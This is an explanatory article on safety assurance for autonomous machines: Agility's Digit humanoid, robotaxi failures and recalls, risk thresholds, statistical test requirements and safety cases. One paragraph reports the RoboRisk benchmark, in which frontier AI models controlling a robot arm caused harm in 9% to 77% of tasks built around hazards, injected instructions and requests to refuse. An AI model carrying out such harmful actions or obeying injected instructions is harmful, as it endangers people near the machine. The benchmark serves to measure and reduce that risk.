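# Safety assurance before autonomous machines act in the physical world

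## What has to be settled before a machine acts alone in the physical world?

Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. Engineers have done this for decades for aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors, and they now have to do it for driverless cars, warehouse robots and other machines that choose and carry out their own actions without a person controlling or continuously watching them. Such a machine can injure someone before anyone reaches a stop button, so whoever permits it to run has to judge the safety evidence beforehand.

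Digit, a two-legged humanoid robot from the American company Agility (Agility Robotics until March 2026), is now approaching that judgement. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic totes from mobile robots and sets them on conveyors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that the operator, the logistics company GXO, has counted more than 100,000 totes so far. Until now, every Digit at a customer's site has worked behind physical barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026 and intends to run near people without barriers.

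The barrier is there because a two-legged robot has to keep balancing and can fall, as Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst explains in Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is a robot losing its balance while someone stands within reach of the fall, and Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms unloaded. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. For a falling robot, the likelihood is roughly how often the robot falls, times the share of the time that someone is within reach, times the chance that this person fails to get clear.

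The barrier changes only the middle term, how often someone is within reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot falls once in 1,000 hours. In 65,000 hours, about the total that Agility reports for Digit, it would fall 65 times, but the barrier would keep everyone too far away to be hurt. Without the barrier, if someone were within reach 2% of the time, an average of 1.3 of those falls would happen with a person within reach. This assumes that falls are no more likely near people, which is doubtful, since a person stepping out can make a robot stop suddenly and fall.

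Agility Robotics starts from three questions in *Built for the Real World*: "safe for what? For where? And for whom?" The answers make up most of what engineers call the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For Agility's robot Digit, these include a factory or warehouse floor and trained adult employees. The company says that customer-facing work in a place like a grocery store, where there are children, will need far more advanced technology and more evidence.

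The last of the basic terms is the safe state, a condition the machine can enter when something goes wrong and in which the risk is acceptable. Cutting the power often puts a robot arm on a fixed base into a safe state, but Digit falls over without power. The company learned this after adding a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with the robot failed, the robot fell, which created a risk that nobody had accounted for. Later versions carry the safety controller on board and come to a controlled stop before the power cuts out, and Digit 5 can also sit down.

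### Automation, autonomy and AI

Discussions of autonomous machines often conflate automation, autonomous operation and AI. Automation means that a machine, such as a conveyor belt, does a task a person would otherwise do. Autonomous operation is narrower and means that the machine chooses and carries out actions with no person controlling it or continuously watching it. AI, in the sense that matters most for safety assurance, is a way of building the machine. It usually means a learned component, most often a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules.

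A conventional aircraft autopilot can fly hands-off, holding height and heading by fixed control rules rather than learned ones. While pilots watch it, the flight is automated but not autonomous in the strict sense. Comparable rules do operate autonomously on a spacecraft out of contact with Earth, and NASA's Natasha Neogi said on a panel covered by Aerospace America that the space industry has run autonomous systems without AI. On the same panel, Kim Wasson, who leads autonomy certification at the aircraft maker Joby, called AI an implementation choice, one set of tools for producing behaviour that may or may not involve autonomy. AI without autonomy is just as common, as in a neural network that is trained to mark suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist but doesn't move anything.

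Autonomy makes assurance harder by removing the person who might have caught an error, and learning does so by removing the written rules that an engineer could have inspected (a later section covers learned components). Digit 5 presents both difficulties. Agility already trains some of Digit's skills by machine learning, but this mattered little for the safety of bystanders while a plexiglass wall separated them from the robot. Without the wall, their safety depends on the robot detecting them, which Digit 5 does with AI algorithms and new sensors. An independent safety controller can intervene if the main control software makes a bad decision, but to protect a person walking into the robot's path, it presumably needs a correct detection first.

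### What physical action changes

Software developers can limit the damage from mistakes by running a program in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do no damage), rehearsing an operation without executing it, or restoring a system from yesterday's copy. A forum post, *Open questions in physical AI safety*, argues that these safeguards provide estimates rather than guarantees once a model has a body. A simulated floor only approximates the real one, and a broken wrist can't be undone. The post goes too far when it says the older problem of keeping robots from bumping into people is solved. Agility kept its legged robots behind plexiglass, which suggests that the problem is not solved for legged machines.

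*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, reports on RoboRisk, which measures the harm AI models do when they control hardware. Its 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks cover hazards during execution, injected instructions and requests a robot should refuse. Six frontier models controlling a robot arm caused harm in 9% to 77% of the tasks. The tasks are designed to provoke harm, so these figures are not accident rates for ordinary work. They do show that a model's general ability is not evidence that it will control a robot arm safely.

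Whether an action is harmful also depends on what is around the machine. George Pappas, a robotics researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that a robot can safely pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand, though the request may sound reasonable in both cases. Robots used to work in predictable places, where shutting down at a preset limit was often enough. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a robot can also complete its task but leave a person, an appliance or an object in a dangerous state, which a test that records only success or failure will miss.

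A machine must also make correct decisions in time. At 105 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 15 metres in half a second, so a correct decision that arrives half a second late may be useless. RT-Safe, another test in the *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* survey, therefore lets the environment keep changing while the model computes its response. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that detecting an error cannot prevent harm unless an intervention is still feasible and comes in time. A fast machine can also make many mistakes even if its error rate is low. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) calculates that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

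Stopping is often the right response to a problem, but a car that would be safe stopped at the kerb is an obstacle in a live lane of an elevated road. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis of Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan. The news agency AP reported that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic. One of them read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger got out alone. Vehicles stood on overpasses and elevated roads, and some passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police described a system malfunction and reported no injuries, while Caixin Global (2026) mentioned minor collisions and a suspected failure that had triggered safety stops. If that account is right, the cars did what their designers wanted a car in trouble to do.

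Wuhan also shows that a fleet can fail in a way that human drivers rarely do. Machines that share software, a server or a map can fail together from one defect or event, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the robotaxi company Waymo, a Google subsidiary, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, after cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Every car in the fleet was capable of driving into closed lanes, though only a handful had done so.

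Shared software also has an advantage, because one repair can reach every vehicle, but it has to be the right repair. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that within days three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

### What an approver must know

Before an autonomous machine runs, it has to be approved by a regulator, an independent certification body, or the company using it at its own site. Whoever approves it needs to know three things.

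1. What is the machine meant to do, and where?
2. How can it cause harm?
3. What evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Detailed guidance from the University of York follows much the same order. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, begin with the machine's capabilities, its operating scenarios and its "operational domain model", their term for an operational design domain. They ask the developer to define these and show that the definition is good enough to support safe operation. If it leaves out wet floors, for example, no later argument about falling can be relied on there. They also require a separate argument for what happens outside the stated conditions, because machines do stray from them. A driverless car, for instance, has to recognise that it has reached the edge of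 its domain and respond sensibly.

A robot can cause harm even when none of its parts has failed. Engineers have long-established methods, known as functional safety, for faults such as a failed joint in Digit's leg. But Digit could also mistake a crouching worker for a box while in perfect working order. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) assigns such cases to a complementary approach, "safety of the intended functionality", which covers systems that work as designed but meet situations beyond their abilities. Waymo's trouble with closed lanes looks like this kind of failure. According to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a safety specification should state what it protects, which situations count as hazards, when the condition must hold, and what authority the machine has. Authority matters for the safeguards as well. Digit 5 makes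 its safety decisions on board, and the software that coordinates the fleet has no part in them.

The third question assumes that some risk will remain. The National Academies' report says that no system is free of risk, and counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that context. That level may differ for the same aircraft in commercial and military use, and the Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would. Hawkins and colleagues leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others. That is reasonable for an engineering method, but a developer could follow every step and still not know how safe the system has to be.

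Published standards settle part of this for many machines, but none of them fully covers Digit. The standards body BSI explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, that the main industrial robot standards leave out the risks of moving around, and that the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. A study group of the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without active balancing. ISO is developing a standard for self-balancing industrial robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which has reached the committee draft stage.

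The evidence itself comes in four main kinds, which developers often bring together in a structured argument called a safety case.

- Analysis works out from the design and its surroundings which hazards exist, what could cause them and how bad the result would be.
- Testing puts the machine, or a simulation of it, into chosen situations and records what it does.
- An operating record counts what has happened in real use.
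- Safeguards, such as a barrier or a separate safety controller, limit the harm when something else fails, and they support a claim of safety only as far as someone has shown that they work.

None of these carries over automatically from one use to another. An approver can learn a good deal from Digit's 65,000 hours about how often the older models fall, but much less about whether Digit 5 will detect a person in time, because the barriers kept people away and the detection system is new. The argument that it will detect people in time needs new analysis and tests. The chip maker NVIDIA, whose computers will run the detection, says the two companies will check Digit's safety software and AI components against industrial safety standards before a third party certifies them.

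Agility expects to give the first customers access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, but the robot's ability to work in shared space is still a development goal. GXO's next two warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, will start early in 2027 with Digit 4, which needs barriers, and move to Digit 5 when it becomes commercially available.

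## How safe is safe enough, and how much testing would show it?

Anyone who lets Digit 5 work without barriers accepts some chance that the robot will hurt a worker. To decide whether that chance is small enough, they need a threshold and enough evidence that the risk is below it. A stricter threshold requires more evidence, and the strictest threshold in use would require more than any test programme could supply.

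### Where to set the threshold

Aviation has the best-known fixed number. In the 1970s NASA was sponsoring research on fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and needed to know how reliable the computers had to be. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a column from about 2020 on what carmakers could learn from aviation, recounts that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first wanted the controls to be as reliable as the wings, which never fall off. Engineers could not design to "never". In May 1974 the FAA settled on a probability of one in a billion per flight hour for any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. (Less severe failures have looser limits, which a later section covers.)

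A fixed numerical safety target applies equally to every manufacturer, but someone has to choose it, and it works better for component failures than for errors of judgement. An engineer can estimate how often three computers will fail on the same flight, but has no comparable estimate of how often a car will misread a closed lane.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" rather than to meet a numerical target. Since a 1949 court case over a miner's death, this has meant adding a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, added in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an industrial activity should not expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. The risk on American roads is close to that limit. The US Department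 of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths, or about 1 for every 9,300 people in a population of 340 million.

Under this duty, a robotaxi company whose cars are already safer than human drivers would still have to fit a cheap sensor if it prevented further deaths. But someone must estimate how many deaths the sensor would prevent, and for rare failures that is as hard as estimating the risk itself.

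For cars, the usual threshold is the average human driver. This is a sensible way to judge whether replacing people with machines would reduce harm, but *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls it "a particularly weak requirement". If machines did all the driving in the United States and were only as safe as people, they would kill about 100 people a day, and machines 100 times safer would still kill 365 a year. The average also varies by place. In Waymo's published benchmarks, human drivers have 0.39 crashes with serious injuries per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a car with a rate of 0.2 would pass in San Francisco and fail in Phoenix.

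The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 excludes them by setting the standard at a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. This is closer to what most people would expect of a machine, but nobody has crash statistics for careful and competent drivers alone. Waymo compares its cars in simulation with an attentive, unimpaired driver, but says it can't convert the results into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of the miles and account for half the deaths. Their death rate per mile would be 56% of the average. If they accounted for 70% of the deaths, it would be 78%. A regulator would have to guess which figure is closer to the truth, or judge the machine's behaviour situation by situation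 instead of counting its crashes.

### The argument for not waiting

While a company gathers evidence, human drivers keep causing fatal crashes, so delay means more deaths if the machine would have driven better. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, forecast US road deaths over several decades under policies that allowed automated cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, and hundreds of thousands more in some. New cars take decades to replace old ones, so an earlier start brings the whole transition forward. The model also assumed that automated cars improve with experience on the road.

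These gains depend on automated cars doing a large share of the driving, which is still far off. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* counts fewer than 4,000 American robotaxis against 285 million registered vehicles, and cites a forecast that autonomous vehicles will make up 0.5% of the US light-vehicle market by 2035. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver or safety operator in the vehicle) by the end of June 2026. At the average US death rate, about three people would die over that distance, so even cars that could never be in a fatal crash would have saved about three lives so far. The argument for deploying them quickly therefore rests mostly on gains in later decades.

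By the standard formula for comparing two rates, the cars would have to drive about 58 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 10% lower death rate at 95% confidence. A regulator who adopted Kalra and Groves's early threshold would therefore need evidence other than a count of deaths.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long studied self-driving safety, has a different objection. He told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that deaths per person matter more than deaths per mile, and that robotaxis may lead people to travel more by car. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. This understates the benefit when robotaxis replace car trips, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi could drive more than five times as far as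 a human driver before causing as many. But robotaxi trips that replace train trips add risk with every mile.

Both sides of this dispute often draw analogies to medical trials. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* describes two versions. A neurosurgeon argues that doctors stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, because it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo. The other side replies that regulators would have halted a drug trial with this many deaths. That reply is weak, since a drug trial compares deaths with those in a control group and does not stop at the first one. But the analogy gives two other reasons against fast deployment. Pedestrians, unlike trial patients, have not agreed to share the road with a robotaxi, and the robotaxi's software changes every few weeks, while a drug stays the same throughout its trial.

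Most people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed residents of a Chinese city and concluded that people would tolerate self-driving cars if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. In experiments with more than 4,500 people, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found that one reason is that most drivers believe they are better than average, so a car that is only safer than the average driver seems less safe to them than their own driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, considers human drivers a reasonable starting point for comparison but told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that expansion requires cars to be "magnitudes safer".

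Surveys don't settle what a regulator ought to require, and people may ride in cars that they told a researcher they would refuse. Still, the gains Kalra and Groves describe depend on the public continuing to accept the cars, and one bad crash can end that. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023, and Cruise's parent, General Motors, closed the company in December 2024. A wide margin over the average driver also takes much less driving to demonstrate than a narrow one, which is a practical reason to ask for it.

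### The rule of three

Suppose a machine completes n trials without a failure, and each trial has the same small probability p of failing, independently of the others. The probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The rule of three therefore states that with no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

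If Digit 5 matched Digit's 65,000 hours while working among people and hurt nobody, the bound would be 3/65,000, or one injury in about 21,700 hours. That is nearly 11 years of full-time work for one robot, but a warehouse with 50 robots could still have four or five injuries a year.

If the true failure rate were above the 3/n bound, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20. This does not mean that the rate is probably near 3/n, or that there is a 95% chance that it is below 3/n. The bound also assumes that the trials resemble future use and that failures are independent, which they were not when more than 100 robotaxis stopped together in Wuhan.

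When a few failures have occurred, the tester can use the Poisson distribution. If a machine averages m failures over some distance, the probability of exactly k failures over that distance is e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!. The tester adds these probabilities for k from zero to the number of failures observed, and raises m until the sum falls to 5%. With zero failures, that again gives m ≈ 3. Each failure raises this upper bound on m, so the test must be longer to show the same failure rate.

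| Deaths observed | Upper bound on the expected number (95%) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 294 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 465 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 617 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 760 million |
| 4 | 9.15 | 897 million |
| 5 | 10.51 | 1,031 million |

### Road deaths

The last column uses the latest American death rate. Kalra and Susan Paddock did the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years to do this. They calculated that showing a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles.

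*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts the fatality rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, which raises the target to 294 million miles. The first-half rate can be lower than the full-year rate, as in 2025, when it was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the whole year. At 1.10, the target is 272 million miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of that target. Its cars drove about 100 million of those miles in the first six months of 2026, so Kalra and Paddock's figure of twelve and a half years no longer applies. But the target assumes no deaths, and Zipper counted two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's responsibility. In one, a Waymo was among the vehicles hit in a seven-car crash in San Francisco. In the other, according to Understanding AI's *Human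 drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital.

Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55, which works out to three such crashes. So the number of fatal crashes up to June 2026 is two or three, unless Waymo is still waiting for the police report on another. A death in Dallas in August came after the cut-off. Police said that a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

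Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of 2.3 per 100 million miles, and three give 2.9. The record therefore can't rule out a rate more than twice the national one. It also can't rule out a very low rate, because two crashes are compatible with a true rate of 0.13.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that Waymo's rate of two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is worse than that of American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles for each death. But two crashes are too few to support that comparison. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have two or more fatal crashes over that distance 47% of the time, and a fleet twice as safe would have them 19% of the time. The comparison is also too harsh on Waymo, because the national figure counts deaths across all miles driven, while Waymo's counts every fatal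 crash involving one of its cars across only its own miles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash in 100.

Koopman told The New Republic that Waymo will have to drive a billion miles before anyone knows how the fatalities turn out. Zipper cites an earlier Koopman estimate of about two billion. Both can be right, because the distance needed depends on how safe the cars are. Over a billion miles, human drivers at the current US rate would cause about ten deaths, and a fleet could claim to be better if it had four or fewer. Cars with a fifth of the human death rate would pass that test 94% of the time, but cars with half the human rate would pass only 42% of the time. At two billion miles, the cars with half the human rate would pass about 77% of the time. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo would reach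 a billion miles around the start of 2030, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

Safety can be tested much sooner on less severe crashes. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a crash with an injury about every 265,000 miles, so 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do better on this measure. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurers' road safety institute IIHS, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. But estimating deaths from injury data requires assuming that the same share of crashes is fatal for robotaxis as for human drivers. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport research centre Mcity, suspects that the share may be higher for robotaxis because their passengers are less likely to wear seat belts. That is only a hypothesis, but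 the injury data alone can't refute it.

### One in a billion

The FAA's threshold of one failure in a billion hours is too low to verify practically by flight testing. By the rule of three, showing a rate below it takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 342 years. A single failure would raise the total to 4.7 billion hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined possible ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to fix the faults found during testing and extrapolate the improvement. But each fix produces a new program whose failure rate nobody has measured, and the extrapolation has to go far beyond the data.

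Another approach is to run separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testers can check the rate of one in 100,000 for each program, but the calculation assumes that the failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 by having 27 programmers write the same program separately and running a million tests on each version. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argued that showing two particular programs rarely fail together would require testing them together, which would again take 3 billion hours.

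Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, at City University in London, similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that a feasible test can justify belief in a rate of one failure per billion hours only for someone who already had very good reason to believe it. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and watches a system run for t hours without failing. Under a standard mathematical description of such ignorance, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 10,000 hours without failure, the chance of 10,000 more is one half, and the chance of a billion more is one in 100,000.

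Both papers identify a limit on what testing can establish, but neither proves that such systems are unsafe. Airliners with fly-by-wire controls have flown for decades. For the strictest thresholds, most of the evidence has to come from sources other than testing. The FAA's 1974 memo, for example, accepted a probability predicted by analysis rather than one measured in flight.

### What earlier evidence can add

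Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such evidence with a test record. It starts from a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. But no engineer can honestly give a probability for every rate, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the prior.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applied a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, to driverless cars. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% confident that the rate is at or below this engineering goal". The method then finds the least favourable answer that any prior consistent with that statement would give.

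With no failures, the least favourable prior is easy to find. Call the engineering goal g, the rate that must not be exceeded p, and the assessor's prior confidence c. The worst case puts all the confidence c exactly at g, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and all the doubt just above p, where a bad car is hardest to catch. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

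c·e⁻ᵍⁿ / (c·e⁻ᵍⁿ + (1 − c)·e⁻ᵖⁿ)

If p is the current US death rate and the goal g is a tenth of it, an assessor who starts 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 81 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is no worse than human drivers. The rule of three requires 294 million. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 321 million miles, more than the rule of three requires, and one who starts at 10% needs 560 million. Prior evidence therefore greatly reduces the driving needed, but only if it is strong. Even strong evidence doesn't reduce testing enough for the FAA's threshold, because an assessor who starts 90% confident that a system is ten times better than required still needs 830 million failure-free hours.

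Failures count heavily against a car in this calculation. Over 271.3 million miles, a fleet at the national death rate would have 2.8 deaths on average, and a fleet ten times safer would have 0.28. Two fatal crashes are much more likely in the first fleet than in the second. They would reduce an initial confidence of 90% to 52% at most. The result could be much lower, depending on the lowest death rate that any such car could achieve, which the method also needs once there has been a failure. This calculation counts a crash in which someone ran into a Waymo as a failure of the Waymo. An assessor who left such crashes out would get a far better figure, but would have to leave them out of the human rate as well.

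### Testing the dangerous moments

Simulation can supply some of that prior confidence. It also directly reduces the miles needed, because testers can skip the uneventful ones, which are the majority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles, and that the car hits the pedestrian in one of every 1,000 such encounters. That makes one collision in 100 million miles, and ruling out a higher rate on the road would take 300 million miles without a collision. Simulating only the encounter would take 3,000 runs without a collision.

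In importance sampling, the tester draws dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road, then weights each result by the situation's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which makes the estimate right on average. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to behave dangerously at the few moments when it mattered. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than evaluation through ordinary driving.

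The saving depends on facts that the simulator can't supply. If pedestrians step out once in 20,000 miles, the risk is five times what the tester calculated. The simulated situations also have to include the ones in which this particular machine will do harm. Waymo tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a collection of human drivers' crashes is unlikely to include one like that of October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, according to Understanding AI, another car steering round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Liu estimates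 that about 95% of the situations in which autonomous vehicles have accidents, or hand back control, are routine for people.

Finally, the simulated pedestrian and the simulated camera have to behave like real ones. If low sun blinds the real camera in one encounter in 1,000 but never blinds the simulated one, even three million clean simulated runs won't reveal the problem. So the tester has to validate the simulator by staging the same encounters on a track, or replaying recorded ones, and comparing the results. The most important cases to compare are those where the car only just stops in time. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 3,000 real encounters without a discrepancy to show that the simulator misses a collision in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. That is a big track programme, but a company can complete it before putting the car on the road.

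### After an update, or on a new road

All these totals are calculated as if the fleet were one unchanging driver. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many software versions, and Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because nobody knows whether the next version will be worse. Liu also doubts that it is fair to compare a record accumulated across versions 1.0 to 3.0 with that of human drivers. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might have been the cause. Waymo did not address her suggestion directly, but said that every major update goes through rigorous testing.

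Waymo defends pooling miles from different software versions on the grounds that studies of automatic emergency braking routinely combine several manufacturers' systems, that recent miles dominate its total, and that it assesses each new release separately before deployment. This is a fair defence of the claim that its service has reduced injuries so far, but a much weaker basis for a claim about deaths under next month's software. If Waymo had reset the count at the start of 2026 and nobody had died since, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 3 per 100 million miles. With a reset every three months, it would be about 6, six times the US rate. If every new version reset the count, no fleet of today's size could show that it matches human drivers on deaths before the next version arrived.

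Keeping old test evidence after a software update is riskier than it looks, even when the new version is certainly better. Discarding all of it also seems too severe, since most updates change only part of the software. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues demonstrated the risk of keeping it in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (2020). Suppose, as an invented example, that the old program has a 50% chance of being practically faultless and a 50% chance of failing once in 1,000 hours. After 3,000 clean hours, the chance that it is practically faultless rises to 95%, because a program with the worse failure rate would probably have failed by then. Now suppose that an update makes the bad case ten times better, with one failure in 10,000 hours. The new program is at least as good in every case, yet after 3,000 clean hours the chance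 that it is practically faultless is only 57%, because testing is more likely to miss the rarer fault.

Insurers face the same problem when they price a fleet's risk, but they can use claims, which are much more common than deaths. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a sudden change in risk and each city as partly informative about the others. The estimate for a city is a weighted average of its own record and the combined record of all the cities, with more weight on its own as its miles accumulate. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, Jang gave each city's own record a weight between 0.12 and 0.46. This predicted crashes much better than treating each city alone, so miles driven elsewhere do help estimate the risk in a new place. How much they help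 depends on how similar the places are, and distance is a poor measure of that. Jang notes that downtown Phoenix has more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs.

Expanding to freeways was a bigger step for Waymo than expanding to another downtown, because its human benchmarks leave freeways out and, as Liu notes, its cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. By May 2026 its cars had driven into construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. When cars drove into closed lanes again in November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows regulators that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles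 and other road hazards.

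## How is a case for safety built and challenged?

Test miles alone can't show that a machine is safe enough, so developers combine them with other evidence in a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for a compelling, comprehensible and valid safety case covering a particular use in a particular environment. Offshore oil operators in Britain have had to write safety cases since the public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

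Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the three main parts of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Most safety cases also state the context, meaning where and how the system will work, and any assumptions accepted without proof.

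### A robot in a hospital corridor

Consider an invented robot that carries linen and medicines along a hospital corridor at up to 1 metre per second. Its safety case could begin like this:

- Claim: the robot is acceptably safe while it makes deliveries in the ground-floor corridor.
- Context: the corridor is level, and the people in it include patients with walking frames and visiting children.
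- Argument: the robot is acceptably safe if its developer has found the significant hazards and reduced the risk from each to an agreed level.
- First sub-claim: the robot stops before it touches a person in its path.
- Second sub-claim: the robot does not block a patient's bed on the way to surgery.
- Assumption: the floor is dry.

The evidence for the first sub-claim starts with a calculation. The robot needs 0.3 seconds to detect a person and apply its brakes, and travels 0.3 metres in that time. Braking takes another second and another 0.5 metres. In those 1.3 seconds, someone walking towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second covers 1.56 metres, so the robot has to detect them from at least 2.36 metres away. The developer tests the scanner with dummies in hospital gowns and dark trousers, and it detects all of them from 3 metres. A person coming out of a doorway may appear much closer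 than that, so the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second beside doors, where it can stop within 14 centimetres.

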